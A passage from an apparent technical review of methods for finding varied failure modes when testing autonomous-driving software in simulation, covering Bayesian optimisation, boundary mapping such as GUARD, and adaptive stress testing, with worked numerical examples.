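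Distance is practical because a program can calculate it for any kind of surrogate model, even one that doesn't estimate uncertainty. Sun and colleagues tried six kinds of model in two logical scenarios. The best was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, as Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *LAMBDA*. Gong and colleagues object that these acquisition functions are rather empirical and cannot guarantee that the estimated accident rate converges as fast as possible. This matters less to a tester who is looking for failure modes and doesn't need a rate.

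Wang, Zhang and Peng (2022) modified expected improvement for their tests at a roundabout. According to Wu and colleagues, the modified version puts more emphasis on covering the failure modes and uses information about each test's context to encourage exploration. *Accelerated safety evaluation of automated vehicles using modified Bayesian optimization* (2026) starts from the need for well-defined safety boundaries and still raises rare failure modes as a difficulty.

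Sang, Jiang and Li, in *Efficient Adversarial Scenario Test for Autonomous Vehicles*, search both unknown areas and the areas around known failures. They report four times the search efficiency of random sampling and more than twice that of a standard genetic algorithm. Search efficiency doesn't measure coverage, but they also found many isolated failures that revealed modes the existing algorithms had missed.

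A surrogate model alone doesn't guarantee good coverage. Sorokin and colleagues found that, with the driving system FrenetiX, a surrogate-based search had higher failure coverage than searches that used only one simulator. But in their pedestrian tests, it missed most of the failure clusters.

### Formulas from circuit design

Electronic circuit designers also look for several rare failure regions with few simulations. In *Rare Event Detection by Acquisition-Guided Sampling*, Liao, Qian and colleagues (2024) point out that ordinary Bayesian optimisation concentrates on the region with the lowest score. They propose several changes, which a tester can use separately or together.

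One is to measure improvement from the failure threshold *T* instead of from the lowest score so far:

improvement = max(0, *T* − *s*(*x*)).

In the example, with *T* = 0, this raises the expected improvement to 4.80 for X and 1.23 for Y. X still scores higher because the formula gives more weight to severe failures, but the ratio between the two scores falls from about 65 to about 4.

That smaller lead matters because Liao and colleagues also randomize the choice of the next test. Each candidate's probability of being picked is proportional to its acquisition value, so the one with the highest value doesn't always run. If X and Y were the only candidates, the program would pick Y 1.5% of the time under ordinary expected improvement and 20% under the threshold version.

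They also add a factor for distance. If α(*x*) is the acquisition value and *d*(*x*, *x_i*) the distance to earlier test *i*, the probability of drawing *x* is proportional to

exp[α(*x*) · *D*(*x*)], where *D*(*x*) = (Π *d*(*x*, *x_i*))^(1/*p*).

The symbol Π means the program multiplies the distances to all earlier tests. Liao and colleagues set *p* to 2. If the known worst case is the only earlier test, *D* is √0.02 = 0.14 for X and √0.4 = 0.63 for Y. With the threshold version of expected improvement, the program would then pick Y 52% of the time.

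This factor can become too small to be useful when the budget is large. Suppose that all parameters run from 0 to 1 and that a candidate's distance to each of 100 earlier tests is about 0.5. The product is then 0.5¹⁰⁰, and its square root is about 10⁻¹⁵. The exponent is practically zero for every candidate, so the program reverts to uniform random testing. An earlier acquisition function for circuits, pBOHC, sets *p* to the number of tests, which gives a kind of average distance that doesn't shrink just because there are more tests.

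Another formula is the *probability ratio*, the probability that a score falls below a chosen level divided by the probability that it doesn't. Liao and colleagues introduced it because expected improvement can be almost equal everywhere when there are few results, which makes the random draw nearly uniform. The ratio can make coverage worse, however. If the chosen level is the failure threshold, the ratio is 3 for Y and more than 10²⁰ for X, where failure is nearly certain. Liao and colleagues found that the ratio reaches failure regions faster but risks getting stuck around the first one. They had better results when they combined it with their other changes.

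They tested the methods on mathematical functions with known regions below the threshold, repeating each experiment 30 times. On a function with 25 such regions, ordinary expected improvement found its first region quickly but had difficulty finding others. Random drawing generally found more regions. On a function with three regions, they made the regions smaller by lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 and then to 1. After 80 evaluations, random drawing with a confidence-bound formula found an average of 2.50 of the three regions at a threshold of 3, and 1.87 at a threshold of 1.

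The advantage didn't appear in every test. On a simple function with one parameter and two regions, ordinary Bayesian optimisation with a confidence bound also found both regions every time. On a real amplifier with 14 design parameters, random drawing found more of the rare designs, but a modified version of ordinary Bayesian optimisation found them faster, and the best values were comparable. These rare designs were unusually good ones, not failures. Nobody knew how many separate regions they formed, so the amplifier results can't show that the method covers more regions.

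### Reserving a share of each batch

Wang and colleagues separate exploration from exploitation in their highway-merging tests. Their program picks tests in batches, using part of each batch to exploit what the Gaussian process has learned about failures and the rest to explore areas where its predictions are uncertain. The share used for exploration, ε, starts high and decreases as results accumulate.

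When one formula combines both aims, a large expected improvement can outweigh exploration, as it did when X was chosen over Y in the earlier example. If 20% of a batch is reserved for exploration, those tests run however high the expected improvement is near known failures.

The faster ε decays, the fewer tests explore. Suppose a tester runs 400 tests in 20 batches of 20 and uses half of the first batch to explore. About 88 of the 400 tests explore if ε falls by 10% from one batch to the next, but only 33 if it falls by 30%. If those tests were drawn uniformly at random, the chance of missing a failure region that fills 1% of the parameter space would be 41% with the slower decay and 72% with the faster one. Tests placed where the model is most uncertain should do somewhat better, because they are more spread out.

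Wang and colleagues modelled the opposing driver with game theory. A *level-1* driver, for example, chooses the best response to a simpler driver who doesn't anticipate anyone else's choices. The table shows the failure mode coverage (the volume around the failures found) against a level-1 vehicle.

| Method | Tests | Failure mode coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 400 | 0.0144 |
| Simulated annealing | 400 | 0.0184 |
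| Gaussian process with split batches | 400 | 0.0585 |
| Random reference | 10,000 | 0.0849 |

The split batches covered four times as much as uniform sampling and three times as much as simulated annealing. Only the split batches reached all three failure regions, so their higher score can't come just from finding many failures around one minimum.

### Two failure modes in a motion planner

Awasthi and colleagues tested whether Bayesian optimisation finds more than one kind of failure in a *motion planner*, the part of driving software that chooses the car's path. The car approaches a slower vehicle on a straight, two-lane highway and must follow or overtake it. In the first experiment, they varied the speeds of both vehicles and the gap between them.

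Awasthi and colleagues first ran a full grid of 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 tests and clustered the results. In 56 tests the car left the road. In 52 others the planner failed before the car moved, because the solver, the program that calculates the car's path, could not find a solution. They then ran the search ten times for each of four combinations of score and acquisition function. Each search started with 15 tests and stopped when it had found at least one failure of each kind, or after 150 tests. This stopping rule suits an experiment, but it requires the grid results, which a tester of new software wouldn't have.

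One acquisition function was *probability of improvement*, the chance that a test will be worse than the worst so far. It ignores how much worse the test might be and tends to stay near known failures. The other was *Thompson sampling*, in which the program randomly draws one complete set of plausible scores from the Gaussian process and runs the test that is worst in that set.

The earlier example shows why Thompson sampling explores more than expected improvement. If X and Y are the only candidates, a random draw puts Y below X less than 1% of the time. But if there are a hundred separate unexplored places like Y, at least one falls below X in nearly half the draws. Expected improvement would still choose X every time, because it scores each candidate separately.

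Thompson sampling found both failure modes in every run. Probability of improvement missed one of them in five of ten runs when the score was the car's sideways displacement, and in two of ten when the score was the solver's status. Awasthi and colleagues report that each combination used a mean or median of fewer than 100 tests, an order of magnitude fewer than the grid.

A full grid is a weak baseline, though, because a tester who wants one example of each failure can stop long before the grid is complete. Each failure mode fills about 4% of the grid, so random draws from it would take about 37 tests on average to hit both modes, and 150 tests would miss one or both only 0.4% of the time. Random draws from the continuous ranges might take somewhat longer, since the solver failures lie in a corner, where each grid point represents less space. Even so, probability of improvement did much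 worse than random testing should, and figures below 100 don't show that Thompson sampling did better than random testing.

The second experiment also varied the car's starting position in the lane, the wind and the road's friction. Of 19,800 grid tests, 6,174 ended with the car off the road and 720 were solver failures. Random draws from this grid would find both failure modes after about 28 tests on average, fewer than the 30 tests each search started with. In one run, Thompson sampling with displacement as the score needed 472 tests to find a solver failure. Random draws would take that long less than once in ten million runs.

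The choice of score explains much of this. When the solver fails at the start, the car never moves, so the simulator records its starting displacement of 1.75 m, which is below the 3.5 m at which a test counts as off the road. A solver failure therefore looks like a harmless test, and the search avoids the area around it. Awasthi and colleagues solved this by alternating between the two scores from one iteration to the next, which reduced the mean, median and spread of the number of tests needed to find the smaller failure mode.

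### Poor kernels and sudden jumps

When the length scale is too long, the model's uncertainty is low even far from any test, so the search can treat large areas as safe after a few passed tests. If it is too short, each test affects predictions only in its immediate surroundings. The predictions are then much the same at all unexplored points, and the search gains little over random testing. Estimating the length scale from the data doesn't always help. If all the starting tests land where the score changes smoothly, the estimate will be too long for regions where it changes less smoothly.

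The buggy patch in the cut-in example shows how this can make a search miss new failures. Suppose the model predicts 11 m inside the patch, based on the passing tests around it, with an uncertainty of 2.5 m. With a failure threshold of 1 m, the predicted chance of failure is 0.003%. The greatest possible distance in the scaled rectangle is 1.41, so the product of probability and distance is at most 0.00005. A test right beside a known failure, such as X, has a value of 0.02, about 400 times as high. Distance weighting therefore only helps to find failures where the model predicts more than a negligible chance of failure. Tests reserved for exploration don't depend on that prediction, so they can still reach the patch.

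A rougher kernel makes the model less confident between tests. Moss and colleagues use one called *Matérn 1/2* because it allows more variation between neighbouring points:

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = τ² exp(−distance / ℓ).

The smooth kernel given earlier leaves an uncertainty of 10% of τ at a tenth of a length scale from a single test, while Matérn 1/2 leaves 43%. A search with the rougher kernel is less likely to miss a jump, but it needs more tests to rule out a failure in any given region.

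Another remedy is to model the chance of failure instead of the score. Moss and colleagues' system under test reports only pass or fail, and their model converts these results into a probability of failure. How far the score drops then has no effect on the model. Feng and colleagues also combine classification with a Gaussian process in their adaptive cut-in tests. The disadvantage is that a near miss is recorded the same way as an easy pass. Awasthi and colleagues saw this with the solver's status, which gave the model no guidance until the search happened to find the first failure.

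### Many parameters

Fitting a Gaussian process to *n* tests takes time proportional to *n*³, so fitting ten times as many tests takes about a thousand times as long. Wu and colleagues consider the method ineffective for problems with more than ten parameters and several thousand tests. Liao and colleagues reduce this time by fitting their model to a subset of the results. They divide the scores into intervals and draw the same number of tests from each, which also gives rare low scores more influence.

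Distance is also less useful when there are many parameters. If each parameter runs from 0 to 1, the average distance between two random points is 0.52 with two parameters and about 1.5 with 14. The standard deviation is about 0.25 in both cases. With 14 parameters, most candidates are therefore roughly equally far from any given failure, so a distance factor mainly excludes near-duplicates.

Wu and colleagues' own method, LAMBDA, repeatedly divides the parameter space into promising and unpromising parts. It then gives extra weight to promising parts where it has run few tests. On an artificial five-parameter function, which they designed to be hard by including many separate regions, LAMBDA reached 95% coverage up to 6,000 times as fast as random search. Their driving test was much easier, with two parameters and large, almost connected failure regions. They measured performance with F2,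 a version of the F1 score that gives more weight to recall. Even random search scored above 0.9 out of 1 within 5,000 tests, while LAMBDA averaged 0.96. The large gain on the artificial function may carry over to driving software with small, scattered failure regions, but this test couldn't show that because its failure regions were large and almost connected.

### Setting the exploration weight

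Most of these methods have a setting that determines how much they explore, and a poor choice can cancel their advantage. In the illustration, the tester could raise the distance to a power *a*:

probability of failure × distance^*a*.

If *a* is below about 0.1, the search goes back to X. If *a* is above about 2.5, it goes to a remote corner, 1.2 away from any known failure, where the chance of failure is only 5%. For any value in between, it goes to Y, but the tester can't work out these limits in advance because they depend on how far apart the failure modes are.

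In each iteration, Moss and colleagues pick three tests, each with a different formula. One is for exploration, one refines the boundary of the failure region, and one comes from inside the predicted failure region. When they picked tests only from inside that region, the search covered little of the parameter space.

Their exploration formula also takes account of how common each situation is. It picks the test with the highest value of

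σ(*x*) · *p*(*x*)^(1/(α*t*)),

where *p* is the exposure distribution, *t* the number of the iteration and α a setting for the speed of the change. Suppose α is 1 and two equally uncertain tests have exposures of 0.01 and 0.000001. In the first iteration, the common one has 10,000 times the weight of the rare one. By the tenth, it has only 2.5 times the weight, and by the hundredth 1.1 times. The search therefore starts with ordinary traffic and gradually spreads over the whole parameter space. Wang and colleagues' exploring share shrinks during the search, whereas Moss and colleagues keep theirs at a third of all tests and change where those tests go.

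## Mapping the boundary between passing and failing

A search can look for the edge of a failure region instead of the lowest scores. Once the tester knows where the edge is, they know the region's extent, and more tests deep inside it add little. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the invented cut-in software fails whenever the gap is below 18.5 m. A tester who has seen a failure at 10 m and a pass at 30 m can keep testing halfway between the longest gap that failed and the shortest that passed. The next five tests, at 20, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and 18.125 m, narrow the edge down to a range of about 0.6 m. Five random tests between 10 and 30 m would leave a range of about 6.5 m on average. Five tests below 10 m would produce worse crashes but leave the range at 20 m.

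With two parameters the boundary is a curve, and with five it is a four-dimensional surface, so a tester can't locate every part of it by halving intervals. The boundary is a level set, meaning the set of all points with the same score, which here is the failure threshold. *Level-set search* uses a surrogate model to choose where along the boundary to test next.

### How GUARD picks its tests

Tu and colleagues developed GUARD at the self-driving company Waabi. It models the score with a Gaussian process and spends a budget of 1,000 tests as follows:

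1. Rescale every parameter to run from 0 to 1.
2. Run 200 tests, each at the point where the model is most uncertain. This spreads them over the parameter space.
3. Fit the kernel's length scales to these results.
4. Run each remaining test at the point with the highest value of βσ(*x*) − |μ(*x*) − γ|, and update the model with its score.
5. Refit the kernel after every 50 tests.
6. When the budget runs out, divide the parameter space into pass, fail and unknown regions.

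In step 4, μ is the predicted score, σ its uncertainty and γ the failure threshold. The first term rewards uncertainty, and the second penalises distance from the threshold in either direction. Tu and colleagues set β to 0.5.

The table compares two candidate cut-ins under this rule, with a threshold of 1 m.

| | Deep in the wedge | Near the wedge's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score μ | −6 m | 1.4 m |
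| Uncertainty σ | 1 m | 2 m |
| 0.5σ | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Distance from the threshold | 7 | 0.4 |
| Value of the rule | −6.5 | 0.6 |

GUARD tests the cut-in near the edge, which could pass or fail. If the lowest score so far were −7 m, expected improvement would choose the cut-in deep in the wedge, which is almost certain to fail.

With β at 0.5, the rule explores very little. As long as the model predicts both passes and failures, its predictions cross the threshold somewhere, and the rule has a positive value there. The search therefore picks only points whose predicted score is within half a σ of the threshold. An untested region with a predicted score of 10 m and an uncertainty of 8 m has a 13% chance of failure, but its value is 4 − 9 = −5, so the search doesn't test there yet. With β at 2, its value would be 7, higher than the 3.6 for the cut-in near the edge.

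GUARD thus relies mostly on the first 200 tests to find separate failure regions. When Tu and colleagues left these tests out, the share of failures that GUARD recovered fell from 58.9% to 52.1%. That share varied by nearly nine percentage points between trials, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Refitting the kernel matters because the parameters affect the score very differently. One might be a speed between 20 and 30 m/s and another a road curvature between −0.002 and 0.002. GUARD gives each parameter its own length scale and corrects it as results come in. Without both the rescaling and the refitting, GUARD classified only 0.04% of the space.

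### Pass, fail and unknown

After the last test, the model gives every point a probability of passing:

P(pass at *x*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − γ)/σ(*x*)).

The pass region contains every point where this probability is at least α, the confidence level that the tester has chosen. The fail region contains every point where the probability of failing is at least α. Everything else is unknown. (The algorithm listing in the paper has the signs reversed, so a program copied from it would swap the pass and fail regions. The definitions here follow the paper's equations.)

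| Predicted score | Uncertainty | Chance of passing | α = 0.7 | α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 2 m | over 99.9% | pass | pass |
| 3 m | 2 m | 84% | pass | unknown |
| 1.4 m | 2 m | 58% | unknown | unknown |
| −6 m | 1 m | almost 0% | fail | fail |

Tu and colleagues used α = 0.7 for their main results. At that level, a point can count as a pass even though the model gives it a 30% chance of failing. A higher α makes the labels more reliable but leaves more of the space unknown.

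### Ten scenarios with five parameters each

Tu and colleagues tested every method on ten logical scenarios, including cut-ins, merges, lane changes and a braking car ahead. Each method had the same 1 m failure threshold and budget of 1,000 tests per scenario. They repeated the experiment five times.

GUARD was compared with several methods that divide the parameter space into cells or fixed values. Grid testing used four values per parameter. Two-way testing includes every combination of values of any two parameters in at least one test. Conformal inference, a statistical method, adapts the size of its cells to the results. *HiddenGems* (Petrov, Fang and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed a boundary search that learns from its results, but that search labels whole cells.

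| Method | Space classified as pass or fail | True failures recovered | Predicted passes that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.89% |
| Grid | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| Two-way | 92.2% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| Conformal inference | 89.6% | 16.6% | 23.8% |
| HiddenGems | 72.8% | 14.8% | 16.0% |

The first column is what Tu and colleagues call coverage, which can be high even when testing finds no failures. A tester who marked the whole cut-in rectangle as a pass without running any tests would classify 100% of the space, but would find none of the failures and be wrong about 17% of the predicted passes. Grid testing reached 87.7% coverage but missed three quarters of the failures.

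The last column gives what the paper calls the *false positive rate*, where "positive" means a pass. It is the share of predicted passes that are actually failures. The more usual definition is the share of true failures that are predicted to pass, which gives a much higher figure. The published averages imply that of every 100 true failures, GUARD marked roughly 59 as failures and 25 as passes, and left 16 unknown. Grid testing marked about 67 as passes. Even on the paper's definition, about one in 17 of GUARD's predicted passes would fail. That error rate is low enough to help decide where to test next, but far too high to support a claim that the software is safe at those points.

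The true failures in this comparison are approximate, because Tu and colleagues ran a fine grid for each scenario and interpolated between the grid points. Interpolation misses any failure region small enough to fit between those points and smooths out sudden jumps, which favors a model that assumes smooth scores. GUARD might do worse on software with something like the buggy patch.

### How much of the gain comes from testing the edge

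Even with the worst-case formulas that Tu and colleagues tried, GUARD recovered about twice as many failures as grid testing. With the lower confidence bound, 5.99% of predicted passes failed, almost the same as with GUARD's own rule. HiddenGems also uses a Gaussian process to search for the boundary, but it recovered only 14.8% of failures with six values per parameter. Most of GUARD's lead therefore seems to come from predicting scores at every point instead of labelling whole cells. The experiment didn't try the same model with uniform random tests, so how much the choice of tests adds is unknown.

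Geometry may also help explain why these formulas did so well. GUARD's map of the planner marked 18.5% of the parameter space as failing. If the failing region were a single five-dimensional cube inside that space, about 81% of its volume would lie within a tenth of a parameter's range from its surface. With five parameters, even a search for severe failures often lands near the boundary.

*Trade-Offs in Bayesian Active Learning for Feasible Region Identification*, by Nikova, Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues, also compared search rules and found small differences. It tested an automatic emergency brake in a scenario where a car reverses out of a parking space, hidden behind another parked car. The two parameters were the speeds of the reversing car and the approaching one. Engineers call all the designs or situations that meet the requirements the *feasible region*, which here meant those without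 a collision. The region had two separate parts, and the score jumped at the edges because the simulator calculated severity differently after a collision.

Each search started with 20 tests and added 100 more, and Nikova and colleagues ran each one ten times. They measured the resulting maps with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect map and 0 for guessing. All seven rules ended between 0.87 and 0.89, but they collected very different tests:

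| Rule | Safe situations among the 100 added tests | Quality of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Four rules that aim for the boundary | 34 to 41 | 0.88 to 0.89 |
| Probability of being safe × variance | 68 | 0.87 |
| Two rules that vary the balance between safety and uncertainty | 54 | 0.87 to 0.88 |

Nikova and colleagues wanted many safe examples because engineers often need designs well inside the feasible region. A tester who wants failures to show to developers could instead multiply the probability of failure by the variance. If the result carries over, this would yield more failures with little loss in map quality. However, one two-parameter scenario is weak evidence for this, and the rules differed much more on some of the paper's other engineering problems.

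### Comparing two versions of the software

A map lets developers see where a new version has become worse. Tu and colleagues made their planner more aggressive and mapped both versions. The share of the space marked as failing rose from 18.5% to 24.0%, and the share marked as passing fell from 69.8% to 66.9%. Comparing the maps shows where the original passes and the aggressive version fails, and developers can run each of those points as a concrete test. In one of them, a lane change next to merging traffic, the original drove safely but the aggressive version collided.

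Because both maps contain errors, some of these points will not be real regressions. Checking whether a point is one takes two simulations, one with each version.

### Boundary searches before GUARD

Boundary search for autonomous vehicles goes back at least to *Automated generation of diverse and challenging scenarios for test and evaluation* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Gupta, 2017). *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) describes the approach in detail, with robot submarines as the main application. A *performance boundary* is a place where a small change in the test causes a large change in behaviour. In one simulated mission, moving an obstacle by 0.01 on a normalised scale made the difference between a collision and a safe return.

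Mullins scores each candidate by its nearest earlier tests:

(spread of their scores)^*g* × (average distance to them)^*v*,

where *g* and *v* set the balance between exploitation and exploration. A point between a very good result and a very bad one gets a high value, especially if both are far away. Unlike GUARD's rule, this one needs no failure threshold, so it can also find the boundary between, say, finishing a mission and turning back early.

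Randomness blurs the boundary between passing and failing. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) show how currents and navigation errors gave three runs of the same mission three different outcomes. They used artificial functions to measure *boundary precision*, the share of tests within 0.01 of the true boundary, and *boundary coverage*, the share of the boundary region that the tests had sampled. The search beat evenly spread tests when the blur was small. Once the blur reached a standard deviation of 0.35, the whole space was uncertain, and the search spread its tests just as evenly.

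In *Safety Performance Boundary Identification of Highly Automated Vehicles*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2022) mapped the boundary for a car driving between two others when the one in front brakes. Three parameters with 40 values each gave 64,000 possible tests. They ran 2,560 of these (4%) and trained a small neural network on the results. They then followed the network's slope towards danger from 640 random points, noted where each path crossed from safe to collision, and fitted a smooth surface through the crossings. The surface correctly identified 97.42% of collisions and wrongly marked 0.29% of safe tests as collisions.

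These figures are far better than GUARD's, but the task was easier. The system under test was a smooth, standard car-following formula, and there were only three parameters. The fitted surface gives one critical speed for each combination of braking and gap, so it couldn't represent a second failure region beyond a safe one, like the buggy patch in the cut-in example.

### Following the edge, and separating two edges

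*Efficient Exploration of Autonomous Driving System Safety Boundaries* (2026) borrows contour tracing from image processing, where a program follows the outline of a shape. The search first locates the collision boundary, then reconstructs it from there. Its starting tests are either random or taken from the boundary of a reference driver model. Using the reference model helps if the software fails in roughly the same scenarios as that model.

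The method is designed for scenarios with two parameters, where the boundary is a curve that can be followed in only two directions. Following the boundary of one region also doesn't lead to another region with a separate boundary. In the cut-in example, following the edge of the wedge would never lead to the patch, so one of the starting tests would have to reveal it.

*ScenePilot* (2026) targets situations that a car could physically get through but that the driving software fails to handle. These situations lie between two boundaries, one where a collision becomes unavoidable and one where the software starts to pass. In the cut-in example, at a closing speed of 10 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² without delay needs a gap of 6.25 m, and the invented software needs 18.5 m to pass. The failures worth fixing occur at gaps between 6.25 m and 18.5 m. A map of the software's boundary alone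 would also include the unavoidable collisions below 6.25 m.

### When to map and when to search for failures

A boundary map suits a tester who has a handful of parameters and a score that changes smoothly, and who needs to know both where the software is safe and where it fails. The tester also needs to be clear about what counts as a failure. GUARD concentrates its tests around one threshold, so if a regulator later asks for a distance of 3 m instead of 1 m, the map may be poor near the new threshold. Batsch's *Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for the Investigation of Critical Scenarios* offers a choice between modelling one threshold accurately and modelling the whole scenario space. The second option is safer if the threshold may change.

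Each added parameter makes the boundary much larger. Spacing tests about a tenth of the range apart along a flat boundary takes roughly 10 tests with two parameters, 10,000 with five and a billion with ten. GUARD can use 1,000 tests with five parameters because its model predicts the outcomes of the rest, and Tu and colleagues report no results beyond five. A failure search can still work with ten parameters if scores fall as tests get closer to a failure, since it needs to reach only one point.

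Small, scattered failure regions are harder to map. Breaking one square region into 100 small squares with the same total area makes the total edge ten times as long, and the search has to find each square first. If the cut-in software had ten bugs, each with a patch of 0.1% of the rectangle, GUARD's 200 opening tests would hit about two of them. If the model again predicted 11 m around an undiscovered patch, with an uncertainty of 2.5 m, the rule's value there would be 1.25 − 10 = −8.75. The remaining 800 tests would then go to edges the search had already found. For this kind of software, a tester should reserve more tests for exploration or use plain random testing.

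Pass-or-fail scores also remove much of the advantage. At 10 m/s, the cut-in software scores −3.5 m at a gap of 14 m and 12.5 m at a gap of 30 m. A straight line between these two scores crosses the threshold at a gap of 18.5 m, which is exactly where the boundary lies. With only a fail and a pass, the tester would know that the boundary is within those 16 m and would need five more tests to narrow it down to half a metre.

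Mullins' rule has a version for pass/fail results, which replaces the spread of the scores with the share of neighbouring pairs whose outcomes differ. If three of the five nearest tests passed and two failed, six of the ten pairs differ, so the share is 0.6. If all five passed, the share is zero, and so is the whole product, however far away those tests were. The rule then doesn't distinguish an untested area from a well-tested one. A classifier, such as the support vector machine in *Active Learning Optimization for Boundary Identification Using Machine Learning-Assisted Method*, is another option, but it also needs both passes and failures to draw a boundary.

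Some tests produce no score. If the other car never crosses the lane marking, for instance, there is no cut-in and no gap to measure. *An Active Learning Reliability Method for Systems with Partially Defined Performance Functions* (Sadeghi, Mueller and Redford, 2022) points out that the usual Gaussian process methods can't handle such cases, and proposes a hierarchical model for them. Giving these tests an arbitrary safe score, though simpler, would create a jump in the scores that could look like the edge of a failure region.

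## Finding different failures when the whole course of events can vary

In the cut-in example, the other car holds its speed once it has crossed the lane marking, so two numbers, the gap and the closing speed, describe the whole test. Suppose the car can speed up, hold its speed or brake hard, and that it chooses again every half second for ten seconds. Each combination of gap and closing speed then has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible continuations.

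Random testing works poorly here because dangerous sequences often need several unusual choices in a row. Suppose the software fails only if the other car brakes hard for two seconds, which is four half-second steps in a row, and drivers brake hard in one of every hundred steps. If the steps are independent, about one random test in six million contains the right sequence. Real drivers who brake hard usually keep braking for a while, so drawing each step independently also makes this failure look rarer than it is.

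Distances between tests also become misleading. Suppose the other car brakes for two seconds in each of two tests, starting at second 3 in one and second 5 in the other. The events are much alike, but the two lists of choices differ in eight of their twenty entries. A test with no braking differs from each of them in only four. A surrogate model based on the assumption that nearby tests have similar scores would treat the harmless test as closer to each braking test than the other braking test is.

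### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* (AST) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called the *agent* learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the loop described in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the agent chooses what the surroundings do next, such as how a pedestrian accelerates or how large an error a sensor makes. The simulator carries out this choice, lets the system under test respond, and then reports how likely the choice was and whether a failure has occurred. The agent's reward depends on both.

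The method comes from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid each other, and found several categories of near mid-air collision. The results contributed to the system's certification. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to driving. In that paper, an agent with a neural network found failures more efficiently than a tree search did, and the failures it found were more likely to occur.

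Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, give the standard reward for a car approaching a crosswalk:

- 0 when the test reaches a failure
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between car and pedestrian) when the test ends without one
- −*M* at every other step, where *M* measures how unusual the agent's action was.

For example, a crash after ten fairly ordinary actions, each with *M* = 0.5, earns −5, while a crash after ten strange actions, each with *M* = 3, earns −30. A test that ends without a crash, with the pedestrian 2 m away, earns about −12,000. The agent therefore learns to cause a failure, and then to do so in the least unusual way.

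The distance term guides the agent before it has found any failure. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that without this guidance, the reward for likely actions can lead the agent to take only likely actions and never find a failure. They used go-explore, an algorithm that returns to situations it has already reached and explores onward from there. Without the distance term, go-explore found failures in crosswalk scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve.

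### Why the agent repeats itself

Once the agent can reliably earn −5, switching to a different failure that earns −8 lowers its reward, so training steers it away from that failure. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the car could have prevented the failure. A pedestrian walking into a stationary car is an easy failure to cause because no one else has to behave unusually.

Corso, Du and colleagues saw both problems in a test with two cars and two pedestrians. A failure meant that the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or of the car behind it. The standard reward produced 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian approached the lead car after it had stopped. This was partly because the failure definition applies whether or not the car is moving. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* had already recommended a stricter definition.

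To find avoidable failures, Corso, Du and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that specify a safe distance and the proper response when it is lost. A collision counts as a failure only if the car broke these rules for more than a chosen share of the test. The reward for tests without such a failure depends on the same share instead of on distance. (The published formula subtracts the share, which would punish the behaviour that the search is looking for, so a program copied from it would need the opposite sign.)

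The comparison of the two rewards used a crosswalk with one pedestrian and 1,000 action sequences drawn from each trained agent. The car was usually not at fault in the collisions found with the standard reward, but it broke the rules in every collision found with the new one. In most of those, it broke the rules for over a quarter of the test. In one example, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

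To get more variety, they added a bonus for each failure equal to a constant γ times the average distance between its path and the paths of failures already found. With γ = 2, a failure that would score −8 without the bonus scores −2 if its path is on average 3 m from the earlier ones, which beats repeating the old failure for −5. The table shows the result in the test with two cars and two pedestrians, where both searches ran for the same number of iterations.

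| Kind of failure | Standard reward | With the distance bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car drives too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The two cars come too close to each other | 0 | 6 |

The bonus revealed two new kinds of failure, but 15 of the 25 failures were still of the kind the car could not avoid. Corso, Du and colleagues did not combine the two changes, leaving that to future work. In *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2019) also changed the reward, using tree search on a crosswalk scenario, and found more diverse and relevant failures than standard AST did.

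A more recent paper, *AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), trains a separate agent for each of three kinds of accident: crashes while changing lanes to the left, crashes while changing lanes to the right, and rear-end crashes. For each kind, a language model writes six candidate rewards, and a person picks the best one after watching videos of the resulting crashes. A further reward model, trained on examples, then penalises crashes of the wrong kind and those that the tested car did not cause. In one highway setting, this reward model raised the share of runs with the intended left-lane-change crash from 32% to 89%. At a roundabout, the full method produced the intended crash in at most 24% of runs for any of the three kinds.

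After three rounds of training, AED found all three kinds of failure, or nearly so, in every setting. An earlier method that used one handwritten reward typically found one or two. The comparison favours AED because each of its rounds aimed at a different kind, while the earlier method repeated the same reward. AED also relies on a list of accidents, so it is likely to miss failures that fit none of the entries.

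### Sampling from the distribution of failures

Another solution is to stop looking for a best failure and draw failures at random, in proportion to how likely they are. If τ is a whole course of events and *p*(τ) its probability in ordinary traffic, the *failure distribution* is

*f*(τ) = *p*(τ) / (probability of any failure) if τ ends in a failure, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose software has three failure modes with probabilities of 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.0001. A search for the most likely failure returns the same mode every time. Draws from *f* return the three modes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, so 50 draws have only a 0.5% chance of missing the rarest. But 100 draws would still have a 37% chance of missing a mode that accounts for 1% of failures.

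Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, build these draws one step at a time. Let *v* be the probability that a test will end in failure, given the current positions and speeds. It is 1 in a failure and 0 once the test has ended safely. Anywhere else,

*v*(now) = Σ *p*(*a*) · *v*(next),

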